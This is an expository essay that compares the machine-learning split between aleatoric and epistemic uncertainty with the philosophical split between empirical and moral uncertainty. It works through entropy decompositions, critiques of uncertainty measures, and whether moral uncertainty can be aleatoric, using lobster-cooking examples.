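# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning compared with empirical and moral uncertainty

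## Two ways of dividing uncertainty

Researchers divide uncertainty into kinds because different kinds may call for different responses. Engineers, statisticians and machine learning researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. Philosophers who write about ethics distinguish empirical uncertainty, which concerns facts, from moral uncertainty, which concerns what is right or good. The two divisions developed separately, and it is not obvious how they fit together.

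Suppose a cook is deciding whether to boil a live lobster that is still being shipped from the coast, and that one lobster in twenty dies on the way. The cook cannot tell whether this one will, and treats its survival as a matter of chance. The cook is also unsure whether lobsters feel pain. That uncertainty comes from missing knowledge rather than chance, since lobsters either feel pain or they don't. Even after reading all the biology there is and concluding that they do, the cook could still wonder whether a lobster's pain counts morally, or counts enough to weigh against a customer's dinner, though no further fact about lobsters seems to be missing.

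The essay *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism* draws the same distinction using shrimps. Whether shrimps can feel pain is a question of fact, but someone who knew every relevant fact could still be unsure whether it is right to kill an animal for a small benefit to a human. Legislators face both kinds of question. According to *No Animal Deserves to Be Boiled Alive*, a petition from the animal campaign group Species Unite, the United Kingdom has announced that boiling lobsters alive will be illegal from 2030. The case for such a ban needs a factual premise, that the animals suffer, and a moral one, that their suffering matters.

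### Probability, credence and entropy

A probability is a number between zero and one that measures how likely something is. One common reading is that it is a long-run frequency, so if one lobster in twenty dies in transit, the probability of death is 0.05. The other is that it is a degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence. A cook may have a credence of 0.5 that lobsters feel pain, although there is no series of trials in which lobsters feel pain half the time.

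Many people find credences in moral claims odder than credences in empirical ones. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli remarks that very few would object to talk of a 1-in-1000 chance of an asteroid hitting the Earth, while many would be suspicious of talk of a 35 per cent chance that utilitarianism is true (roughly, the view that one should do whatever produces the most well-being). The easiest reply, which Sepielli accepts only in part, is that people are plainly more confident of some moral claims than of others, and a credence measures that confidence.

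Entropy measures, in bits, how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one outcome is certain. For a question with two possible answers, it peaks at one bit, when both are equally likely. The lobster's survival, at 0.95 against 0.05, has an entropy of about 0.29 bits. The cook's even split over whether lobsters feel pain has an entropy of one bit, as would an even split over whether that pain matters morally. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so it can't distinguish kinds of uncertainty by what they are about or where they came from.

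### Chance and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about an outcome that would remain even if one fully knew the process producing it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which process, or which model of the process, is right. Many writers also define it as the uncertainty that more data would remove. The names come from the Latin *alea*, for the rolling of dice, and the Greek *episteme*, for knowledge (*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, 2025).

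*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the distinction by comparing whether a tossed coin will show heads or tails with whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may find both answers equally likely in each case, which amounts to one bit of uncertainty per question. The uncertainty about *kichwa* is epistemic because a dictionary can remove it, while the uncertainty about the toss is aleatoric because there is nowhere to look up the result. In the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, an American panel reviewing methods for estimating earthquake hazard describes how the uncertainty about a single coin can change from one type to the other. Before the flip, it is all aleatoric. After the coin has landed but before anyone has looked, the same amount of uncertainty remains,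 but it is now epistemic.

Most practical problems contain both kinds. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, work through the example of a structure whose strength averages 50 units and whose load averages 20, with standard deviations of 10 and 4. An engineer who knows those four numbers, and knows that both quantities follow a bell curve, can calculate a failure probability of about 0.27 per cent, which reflects only chance. In practice the engineer estimates the four numbers from limited records, so the 0.27 per cent is itself uncertain. More records would reduce that uncertainty but would not make the load vary less.

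The distinction is nearly as old as probability theory. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) find both kinds of uncertainty in the work of Blaise Pascal, who worked out with Pierre de Fermat how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game of chance, and soon afterwards treated belief in God as a wager on a fact that is either true or false. The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" became established in engineering risk analysis. *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* describes a typical use at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an American repository for nuclear waste. The analysts classified the disruptions that might strike the site over 10,000 years as aleatoric uncertainty, and their own lack of knowledge about the exact values of many inputs as epistemic uncertainty.

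Also in 1996, the risk analyst Stephen Hora argued that the two often cannot be cleanly separated, as *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) recounts. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) made the classification depend on the modeller. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (the engineers' spelling) if not. The meaning of "reducible" is still disputed, since a die roll looks random only until someone measures the throw.

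*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) gave the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty its influential form in deep learning. It describes aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations and epistemic uncertainty as ignorance about which model generated the data. When the paper's network labelled the parts of an image, its aleatoric uncertainty was higher at the edges of objects and for distant objects. In one image the network failed to identify a footpath, where its epistemic uncertainty was high but its aleatoric uncertainty was not.

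The idea of what knowledge can reduce epistemic uncertainty has narrowed over time. According to Gruber and colleagues, Hora included expert judgment, extra variables and a better class of model. Deep learning researchers tend to assume that a big enough network can already represent the truth, so only its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) remain to be found. Moral reflection might count as knowledge in Hora's sense, but it has no clear place in this narrower one.

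### Fact and value

Empirical uncertainty is uncertainty about what is, was or would be the case. This definition is close to the one in *Types of Uncertainty* (Bradley and Drechsler, 2013), which also includes further categories of uncertainty. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or good that would remain if one knew all the non-moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* distinguishes uncertainty about fundamental moral principles from uncertainty about morally relevant empirical facts.

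In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) illustrate moral uncertainty with Alice, who has £20 to spend. She could eat out or pay for four treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows what the money would do in either case, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she can't tell whether she must give the money away or may spend it on dinner. MacAskill and colleagues sometimes write a person's credence in a moral theory as a number between zero and one, without assuming that anyone's confidence is that precise.

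Moral uncertainty is a kind of normative uncertainty, which also includes doubt about other standards. MacAskill and colleagues mention doubt about which theories of rational choice and knowledge are correct. A cook who wonders whether the money already spent on a failing restaurant is a rational reason to keep it open has a normative doubt, though not necessarily a moral one.

The distinction between fact and value is not always clear. Someone who asks whether lobsters are conscious may mean "conscious in a way that matters", which makes a question that looks factual partly moral. But many cases are clear, including Alice's.

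MacAskill and colleagues list Pascal's *Provincial Letters* of 1657 among the older Catholic writings on what to do when one is unsure what morality demands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cautious Jansenists in the seventeenth century held that one must avoid an action with even a small probability of being wrong, while more permissive Jesuits allowed it if, for instance, the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it. The topic came back late in the twentieth century and has received sustained attention since 2000, when Ted Lockhart published *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*.

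### Why the divisions are easy to confuse

Pairing the categories of one two-way division with those of another can be a mistake, even when neither division involves ethics. Physicists divide their errors into statistical and systematic, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman give "statistical" as another name for aleatoric and "systematic" as another name for epistemic. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns against this pairing. Statistical uncertainty, as physicists use the term, comes from having a limited sample and shrinks as the sample grows. Aleatoric uncertainty does not shrink with more data, so statistical uncertainty in this sense belongs with epistemic uncertainty instead.

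The word "epistemic" adds to the confusion when it is applied to moral uncertainty. In ordinary academic English it means "to do with knowledge", and a cook who doesn't know whether a lobster's pain counts seems to lack some knowledge. In that sense, moral uncertainty is epistemic by definition, and there is nothing left to investigate. The technical sense is narrower. *Machine Learning* (2025), which compares how physicists and machine learning researchers use the term, reports that machine learning researchers usually mean uncertainty about a model's parameters after training, which more training data would reduce. It is far from clear what the data would be in the cook's case. Philosophers also have their own uses for the word. When MacAskill and colleagues speak of a person's "epistemic credences", they mean the credences that person ought to have.

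The two divisions use different criteria. The first classifies uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic according to its source and whether it can be reduced, while the second classifies it as empirical or moral according to its subject. Whether the lobster survives and whether it can feel pain are both empirical questions, but the cook's uncertainty about survival is aleatoric and the uncertainty about pain is epistemic. Empirical uncertainty can therefore be of either kind, so knowing that an uncertainty is empirical is not enough to determine whether research would help.

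### Two separate questions

Moral uncertainty is a kind of epistemic uncertainty if a cook who is unsure about the moral weight of a lobster's pain is ignorant of something, in the way that a person who doesn't know Swahili is ignorant of what *kichwa* means. It is a kind of empirical uncertainty if what the cook is unsure of is an ordinary fact about the world. Some philosophers think that moral facts are themselves facts about the natural world, including facts about people, so this second possibility remains open even though the definition of moral uncertainty supposes that one already knows all the non-moral facts.

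If moral uncertainty is epistemic, it may or may not also be empirical. Perhaps there is a truth about whether lobster pain counts morally that no observation of lobsters or people would reveal. The cook would then be ignorant of a non-empirical fact. Or perhaps "counts morally" means something like "would matter to people after careful reflection". The cook would then be ignorant of a fact about people, which patient interviewing might uncover.

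Denying that moral uncertainty is epistemic does not settle the matter either. Suppose a researcher asks passers-by whether a lobster's pain counts and treats the spread of answers as the whole of the uncertainty. If the answers vary randomly, the researcher's uncertainty about the next one is aleatoric, but it is still uncertainty about an empirical fact, namely what the next person will say. Non-cognitivists, who hold that moral judgments are not beliefs that can be true or false, can give another account. On their view, a cook who hesitates to boil a lobster may have all the facts but not have settled on an attitude towards the lobster.

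## What aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty mean exactly

Whether moral uncertainty is epistemic depends partly on what "epistemic" means, and machine learning researchers use several definitions that can conflict. Most of these definitions start from the same formula, which splits the entropy of a prediction into two parts.

### The entropy decomposition

The formula concerns an outcome Y that someone wants to predict and a latent variable J, which is an unobserved quantity that affects Y. J might be a physical fact, such as whether the refrigeration in a lorry works, or it might stand for which of several models is correct. The formula is:

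H(Y) = E[H(Y | J)] + I(Y; J)

H(Y) is the total entropy of the prediction. E[H(Y | J)] is the average entropy that would remain if one knew J, and researchers use it to measure aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information I(Y; J) is the average amount by which learning J would reduce the entropy of Y, and researchers use it to measure epistemic uncertainty.

*probly* (2026) describes this split as standard practice, especially in deep learning. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) points out that the equation follows directly from the chain rule of entropy, a basic theorem of information theory, so it holds whatever J is. Researchers dispute only whether its two terms should be called "aleatoric" and "epistemic".

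Suppose a cook's lobsters travel in a lorry whose refrigeration is as likely to be broken as working. A lobster has a 0.9 chance of surviving if the refrigeration works and 0.1 if it is broken. The cook's forecast of survival is the average, 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. If the cook knew whether the refrigeration worked, the forecast would be either 0.9 or 0.1, and its entropy would be 0.469 bits in both cases. The aleatoric part of the uncertainty is therefore 0.469 bits, and the epistemic part is the remaining 0.531 bits.

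Now suppose the refrigeration makes no difference, so both models give a 0.5 chance of survival. The forecast and the total entropy are the same as before, but the cook would learn nothing about the lobster by checking the refrigeration, so the whole bit of entropy is aleatoric. The table adds two more cases with the same forecast.

| Chance of survival under the possible models (all equally likely) | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
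|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.5 under both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Any value from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 |

Anyone who hears only that the lobster has a 50 per cent chance of surviving cannot tell these cases apart.

### Two opposite models

*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) shows that reasonable definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. To adapt its example, suppose a learner has ruled out every model except two, one on which the lobster certainly survives and one on which it certainly dies. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined as the amount of disagreement among the models that still fit the data, but close to zero if it is defined as the number of those models, because the learner has eliminated all but two of infinitely many.

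The mutual information measures disagreement, so it is at its maximum of one bit for this learner. In 2023, Wimmer and colleagues instead proposed axioms on which epistemic uncertainty falls as the set of possible models shrinks, and is greatest when every chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. In that case the mutual information is only 0.279 bits. One tradition in the wider literature on uncertainty is closer to their view. According to *probly*, that literature also calls epistemic uncertainty "non-specificity", and the usual measure of non-specificity grows with the range of possibilities left open. Other researchers define epistemic uncertainty by how little training data lies near the input. They could not say whether this learner's uncertainty is high or low without knowing where its data came from.

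Alamri and colleagues reply that the measures differ because they correspond to different ways of scoring a forecast. Mutual information corresponds to the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises a forecaster for giving a low probability to something that happens. On that score, two models at opposite extremes are as far from their average as models can be. Alamri and colleagues give the same answer to another of Wimmer's objections. If the plausible chances of survival run evenly from 0.45 to 0.85, the mutual information is about 0.043 bits. If they run from 0.3 to 0.7 instead, it falls to about 0.039 bits, although the range is just as wide. With squared error as the score, the epistemic part would not change.

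The choice between the measures still matters. Disagreement between models measures how much a learner would gain from knowing the right one, while the number of plausible models is a better guide to how much it still has to rule out. The learner with two opposite models would gain the most from knowing the truth, and a single observation would reveal it. A learner that finds every chance from 0 to 1 equally plausible would gain less, because most of its uncertainty would remain even if it knew the right model, but it would need many observations to find that model.

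### What counts as irreducible

The definition of aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. Suppose someone fits a straight line to a curved relationship. Some error will remain however much data they collect, because no straight line fits. Kirchhof and colleagues describe two ways to classify this error. If aleatoric uncertainty is whatever the best model of the chosen type cannot remove, the error is aleatoric. But Hüllermeier and Waegeman regard choosing a more flexible type of model as another way to reduce uncertainty, which would make the error epistemic.

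Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, take the second view and criticize the common estimation methods for missing this part of epistemic uncertainty. Alamri and colleagues put the gap between a model's average forecast and reality in neither category, because they regard it as an external check on the model, not part of its uncertainty.

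*JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring further inputs can reduce even aleatoric uncertainty. In the lobster example, variation in temperature is part of the noise as long as nobody measures it. A thermometer in the lorry would make temperature one of the inputs, so the cook could learn how survival depends on it.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen built their account around cases like this, in which the modeller decides what to investigate. Kirchhof and colleagues adapt their argument to a chatbot that can ask its user follow-up questions. The chatbot's uncertainty about the right answer may be irreducible given only the conversation so far, but it is reducible while the chatbot can still ask another question. On Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's view, the uncertainty is epistemic until the questions stop and aleatoric afterwards, and it becomes epistemic again if the chatbot finds something new to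 ask. They conclude that which label is correct depends on the modeller's choice.

Alamri and colleagues show that whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic can change even when the models and the data do not. Suppose an engineer has trained two networks, and for one input the first gives a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. If the engineer plans to use one of them but has not decided which, the 0.531 bits of disagreement are epistemic, because they reflect an unresolved choice between models. If the engineer plans to average the two, the result is a single predictor that gives 0.5 for this input, and the usual interpretation counts its whole bit of entropy as aleatoric.

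*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) concludes that, in general, the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention and not a property of the data. Quantum events may be an exception. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* argues that they differ from die rolls because standard quantum theory has randomness built into it. "Aleatoric" therefore covers both uncertainty that a given model cannot remove and uncertainty that no model could remove if the standard theory is right.

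Once the engineer has fixed the inputs, the type of model and what counts as a single predictor, the amounts of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are determined, so the labels are not arbitrary. But a statement that some uncertainty is aleatoric is incomplete unless it specifies those choices.

### When more data does not help

Kendall and Gal defined epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that enough data can explain away. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition is inconsistent with the standard measure.

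The proof uses a prediction problem with two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and a hidden bit J that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. At input 0, the label is a fair coin flip independent of J. At input 1, the label equals J. All the training data come from input 0, and the task is to predict the label at input 1. Similarly, a cook might have bought lobsters only from a port where half of them die at random, and then have to predict whether a delivery from another port will survive. At that port, either all the lobsters survive or none do, depending on a machine the cook has never seen.

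Before any data arrive, the uncertainty about the label at input 1 is one bit. Knowing J would remove all of it, so the mutual information is one bit (Young writes log 2, using natural logarithms) and the aleatoric term is zero. Labels from input 0 leave the mutual information at one bit, however many arrive, because they would look the same whether J was 0 or 1. A single label from input 1 reveals J and removes the uncertainty.

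The standard measure classifies all of this uncertainty as epistemic, although by definition it was not, because no amount of further training data would have reduced it. If every uncertainty is either epistemic or aleatoric, it must have been aleatoric. But the aleatoric term was zero throughout, so neither classification fits both the measure and the definition.

The result also holds when J does not completely determine the label. If the label at input 1 matches J nine times in ten, the uncertainty there is 0.469 bits aleatoric and 0.531 bits epistemic, as in the lorry example. Data from input 0 do not reduce the epistemic part. A single label from input 1 reduces it to about 0.211 bits on average, and Young's upper bound implies that less than 0.01 bits remain after ten such labels.

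Real training sets may contain a few examples from almost everywhere, and then the contradiction disappears in theory. Young shows that if any fixed share of the data comes from input 1, the epistemic part eventually shrinks to zero, as the definition requires. But this can take many observations. If one observation in a thousand comes from input 1, at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty remains after 780 observations.

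Young's solution is to say what kind of data one has in mind. An acquisition class is a set of plans for gathering further observations. One such class contains only plans for collecting more data from the same source as the training data, and a larger class might also allow experiments at new inputs. For each class, Young defines the irreducible epistemic uncertainty as the lowest level to which any plan in the class can bring the mutual information. This produces a division into three parts:

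- Aleatoric uncertainty remains even if one knows J.
- Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data from the same source would remove.
- Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty is the part that only data from a different source would remove.

In the two-input problem, all the epistemic uncertainty is mechanism-reducible, so more data of the kind already in hand would not reduce it. An engineer who sees only a high estimate of epistemic uncertainty might pay for such data anyway. It is unclear whether moral questions have anything like a second input, since it isn't obvious what we would observe.

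One could object that by "reducible" people mean reducible in principle, by some data or other. Young replies that this concedes the point, because reducibility then depends on which data one allows. Allowing every possible kind of data would make the definition agree with the measure, but engineers do not build their systems that way. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the usual source, and researchers often test an estimate of epistemic uncertainty by checking that it shrinks as the dataset grows. The reply is fair as far as engineering practice goes, but it is less of a problem for someone who uses "epistemic" only to mean that there is something to know. The proof is new, but Young does not claim to be the first to notice that where an uncertainty comes from and whether one can reduce it are different matters.

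Data can even increase the epistemic part. Suppose two fair coins have landed out of sight, and someone wants to predict the second, with the first as the latent variable. Knowing the first coin would not help, so the mutual information is zero. A sensor then reports that the two coins match. The second coin is as uncertain as before, but learning the first would now reveal it, so the mutual information has risen to one bit. The report has turned one bit of aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty without improving the prediction. Young also finds a small increase in a less artificial setting, where the epistemic term grows from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) as the number of ordinary training observations rises from 2 to 32.

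### Uncertainty relative to a decision

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the confusion to using two words for too many quantities. They find that Kendall and Gal's descriptions of aleatoric uncertainty, together with the entropy formula, cover four different quantities, including the randomness in the training data and the uncertainty a model would still have after seeing infinite data. They find that epistemic uncertainty covers three. These quantities can be equal in special cases but generally are not.

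Their alternative starts from a decision in which someone must choose an action without knowing some fact. A loss function specifies how bad each action would be for each way the fact could turn out. The person picks the action with the lowest expected loss, given their beliefs, and that expected loss is the measure of the person's uncertainty.

Suppose the cook with the unreliable lorry can order a spare lobster. An unneeded spare wastes £3, while a dead lobster with no spare costs £10 in refunds. With a survival chance of 0.5, the expected loss is £1.50 with a spare and £5 without one, so the cook orders the spare, and the uncertainty is £1.50. If the cook knew whether the refrigeration was working, the best choice would be no spare when it was working, with an expected loss of £1, and a spare when it was broken, with an expected loss of 30p. These losses average 65p, which is 85p less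 than £1.50, so checking the refrigeration would be worth 85p. A cook who could return spare lobsters for a full refund would have no uncertainty in this sense, even with the same odds.

Variance and entropy are special cases. The uncertainty is the variance when the action is to name a number and the loss is the squared error, and the entropy when the action is to state a probability for each outcome and the loss is logarithmic. The choice of measure affects how much of the uncertainty seems to be epistemic. In the lorry example, the variance is 0.25, and knowing the state of the refrigeration would reduce it to 0.09 on average, so 64 per cent of it is epistemic. With entropy, the share is 53 per cent.

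Bickford Smith and colleagues divide uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts by comparing current uncertainty with the uncertainty expected after unlimited further data. The division depends on the loss, how the learner updates, and the policy for gathering data. The policy plays the same role as Young's acquisition class. In the two-input problem, the whole bit is irreducible under a policy that samples only input 0, but reducible under any policy that includes input 1. Since nobody has infinite data, they advise engineers to focus less on this division and to estimate how much a realistic amount of new data would help.

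This is probably the clearest account, because it requires people to say what they want to know and why. But it assumes that the loss function is already settled, which is harder to grant when the uncertainty is about what matters.

### Estimates in practice

Engineers have to estimate both kinds of uncertainty from imperfect models, and the two estimates are often strongly correlated. Kirchhof and colleagues report that Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve methods and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both estimates put the inputs in the same order. The two estimates were also about equally good at detecting inputs unlike the training data, which is supposed to be an epistemic task, and at predicting noise in the labels that people gave, which is supposed to be an aleatoric one.

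Some correlation would be unsurprising even with perfect estimates, since unusual inputs may also be noisy. But at a correlation of 0.999, the second number adds almost no information to the first. Bickford Smith and colleagues attribute the overlap to inaccurate estimation from limited data. Kirchhof and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental, and cite Hüllermeier and others, who remark that an agent who doesn't know the process also doesn't know how noisy it is. An estimate of aleatoric uncertainty will therefore be least reliable where epistemic uncertainty is high.

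Young identifies another way an estimate can go wrong. A common method is to train several networks from different random starting points and treat the disagreement between their predictions as the epistemic uncertainty. Young trained groups of eight small networks on the two-input problem, in the version where the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.531 bits. The estimate fell from about 0.33 bits early in training to about 0.0005 bits by the end. When J is unknown, the best forecast is 0.5, and all eight networks learned to give that forecast. Their disagreement therefore almost disappeared, although J was still unknown.

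These findings are evidence against the estimates more than against the concepts. In Young's experiment, the estimate is wrong because it differs from a known true figure, so there is something to estimate.

### The case for keeping the distinction

Critics differ on how much of the distinction to discard. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep both words as rough labels, as long as people also say exactly what they mean. Bickford Smith and colleagues would replace the division with their account based on decisions. *A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning* questions the categories altogether. It proposes judging a forecaster partly by whether its probabilities are coherent, meaning that no set of bets at those odds would guarantee it a loss, and partly by whether an opponent with limited information could exploit them.

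Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier (2026) defend the distinction in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning*. According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale et al. blame the problems on the limits of current mathematical frameworks and accept that the distinction is relative to a model. On this view, a flawed formula for epistemic uncertainty is a reason to look for a better formula, not to abandon the distinction.

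The defence is strongest if it defines the two kinds of uncertainty by what a person knows and treats reducibility as a separate question. In an earlier paper, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction* (2025), Sale, Javanmardi and Hüllermeier describe epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge about the process that generates the data. They add that more data can in principle reduce it, but the definition doesn't depend on this. *JUCAL* similarly treats someone who knows the true probabilities as having no epistemic uncertainty, even if the outcome remains uncertain.

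This definition handles the difficult cases fairly well. A learner with two opposite models lacks knowledge of the process, so its uncertainty is epistemic, whatever its numerical value. The uncertainty in Young's problem is also epistemic, because a person who knew J would have none. Whether anyone can get the missing knowledge, and from what source, depends on the available ways of investigating.

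The definition still requires someone to decide what counts as part of "the process". If the process is a lobster's journey from the coast, on which one in twenty lobsters dies, then someone who knows that rate has only aleatoric uncertainty about whether a particular lobster will survive. If the process also includes the lobster's health and the temperature of its crate, some of the same person's uncertainty is epistemic, because they don't know these things but could learn them from a vet or a thermometer.

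## Where moral uncertainty falls when the two divisions are crossed

A lobster's journey is a process, however much of it one chooses to include, but it is harder to say what process would decide whether the lobster's pain counts morally. If no process does, moral uncertainty may have no aleatoric form. To find out whether it does, we first need to separate what an uncertainty is about from how much a person knows.

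### Nature, object and severity

Bradley and Drechsler classify uncertainty along three dimensions: nature, object and severity. The nature of an uncertainty depends on whether the question is empirical, normative (about what is desirable or should be the case) or modal (about what is possible). A cook planning a delivery faces modal uncertainty if the journey could go wrong in ways the cook has never thought of.

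Uncertainty is about either the actual world or a world that might have been. A cook whose lobster died may wonder whether it would have lived in a colder crate, which is an empirical question about something that didn't happen. The cook may also ask a normative question of this kind, such as whether boiling the lobster would have been wrong if the restaurant had owned a machine for stunning lobsters first. Such questions matter for decisions because someone choosing between two suppliers has to ask what would happen with each, but will use only one.

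Severity is how hard it is for a person to make a judgment, given their information and skill in reasoning from it. Bradley and Drechsler distinguish four levels: ignorance, severe uncertainty, mild uncertainty and certainty. In ignorance, a person has no relevant information. Under severe uncertainty they know enough to make an imprecise judgment, and under mild uncertainty they know enough to make a precise one.

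They illustrate the middle levels with an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a red ball is one third, so uncertainty about red is mild. The probability of drawing a black one could be anything from zero to two thirds, so uncertainty about black is severe. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black is consistent with both choices.

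Moral questions can have any of these levels of severity too. A cook may be certain that it is wrong to torment an animal for fun, and have a fairly precise credence of 0.9 that it is wrong to do so for a slightly better sauce. The same cook may be unable to give a more precise probability than "between 0.1 and 0.6" that a lobster's pain matters as much as a dog's. Bradley and Drechsler think that people are normally in this last position with claims about value. If so, moral uncertainty tends to be severe, but a person can still be surer of a moral claim than of a factual one, as many cooks are surer that cruelty is wrong than that lobsters feel pain.

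Severity is also different from the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Uncertainty about a fair coin changes from aleatoric before the toss to epistemic once the coin has landed unseen, but it is mild both times. None of Bradley and Drechsler's three dimensions captures that change, so we have to add the division separately.

### The four cells

Combining that division with the one between empirical and moral uncertainty gives four cells:

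| | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| **Empirical** | Whether this lobster will survive a journey on which one in twenty dies | Whether lobsters can feel pain |
| **Moral** | ? | Whether a lobster's pain counts morally |

The cook's uncertainty about whether the pain counts is both moral and epistemic only if there is a truth about the matter that the cook doesn't know. If there is, examples for three of the four cells are easy to find. The fourth cell needs a moral question whose answer is a matter of chance, and an example of that is much harder to find.

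There is an argument that the cell must be empty. It uses the idea of an objective chance, which is a probability that belongs to the world and not to anyone's beliefs, such as the chance that a radioactive atom will decay in the next five seconds. The argument has three premises:

1. If uncertainty about a claim is aleatoric, the claim has an objective chance strictly between 0 and 1.
2. Basic moral principles are necessarily true if they are true, and necessarily false if they are false.
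3. Necessary truths have a chance of 1, and necessary falsehoods have a chance of 0.

It follows that uncertainty about a basic moral principle is never aleatoric.

The entropy formula gives the same result if Y is whether the lobster's pain counts and J is which moral theory is true. A typical theory implies either that the pain counts or that it doesn't, so someone who knew J would have no uncertainty left about Y, and the aleatoric term is zero. A cook evenly split between two theories that disagree has one bit of uncertainty, all of it epistemic, just like someone who knows that a lobster is either certain to survive or certain to die, but not which. The aleatoric term would be above zero only if a theory gave the claim that the pain counts a probability between 0 and 1, such as 0.7, which moral theories don't normally do.

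The argument doesn't imply that anyone should be certain about morality, because a necessary truth can have a chance of 1 even when our credence in it should be lower. *Chance and Necessity* (Nolan, 2016) gives the example of adding up a restaurant bill. It is necessarily true that 78 and 113 make 191, but a sensible diner would not bet everything they own that they had added correctly just to win a dollar.

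### Does aleatoric uncertainty need a chance?

The premise about chance follows from defining aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that someone who fully knew the process would still have. If that person would give the claim a probability of 0 or 1, the claim has no aleatoric uncertainty.

The claim that the fourth cell is empty does not follow from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition, on which an uncertainty is aleatory if the modeller sees no way to reduce it. Suppose a cook has read the philosophers and thought hard, but sees no way to settle whether a lobster's pain counts morally. The cook's uncertainty would then be aleatory and belong in the fourth cell, even if no chance were involved. But a new argument from a customer could make the same uncertainty epistemic again, although nothing about lobsters or morality would have changed. The claim is therefore best understood as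 being about aleatoric uncertainty in the stricter sense.

### Could moral principles have been different?

Many moral claims are contingent, meaning that they could have been false. Väyrynen argues in *Against Moral Contingentism* that kicking dogs for fun is wrong, but would not have been if dogs had shells like armadillos and didn't mind. "Boiling lobsters alive is wrong" may likewise depend on whether lobsters suffer. Philosophers call such principles impure, and call a principle pure if it doesn't depend on contingent non-moral facts. One candidate for a pure principle is the utilitarian principle that one should always produce the greatest happiness. The premise about necessity, which Väyrynen describes as the conventional wisdom, concerns only pure principles.

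The conventional wisdom is that moral principles are necessary, yet most philosophers think that the laws of nature could have been different. In *Moral Necessitism and Scientific Contingentism*, Bhogal finds this difference puzzling, because in both domains particular facts vary and general principles seem to lie behind them. A punch that was wrong in the street might have been acceptable in a professional wrestling match, and a ball that broke a window might have bounced off if someone had thrown it less hard. Bhogal thinks the best prospect for justifying the difference lies in intuitions about how moral principles explain particular moral facts, but remains very unsure whether to accept the standard view.

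Some philosophers reject this view. Kit Fine argued in 2002 that necessity has three distinct sources: the identity of things, the natural order and the normative order (quoted in *Fine's Harmless Modal Pluralism*). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality*, Fine treats the resulting metaphysical, natural and normative necessity as equally fundamental, so none reduces to another. Rosen (2017), in *Scanlon's modal metaphysics*, argues that T. M. Scanlon's other commitments should lead him to accept that some pure normative principles are metaphysically contingent and necessary only in a weaker sense. Hattiangadi (2018), in *Moral supervenience*, argues that we can conceive of a case where all the non-moral facts stay the same but a moral truth, such as that suffering is bad, fails to hold, and that such a case is therefore possible.

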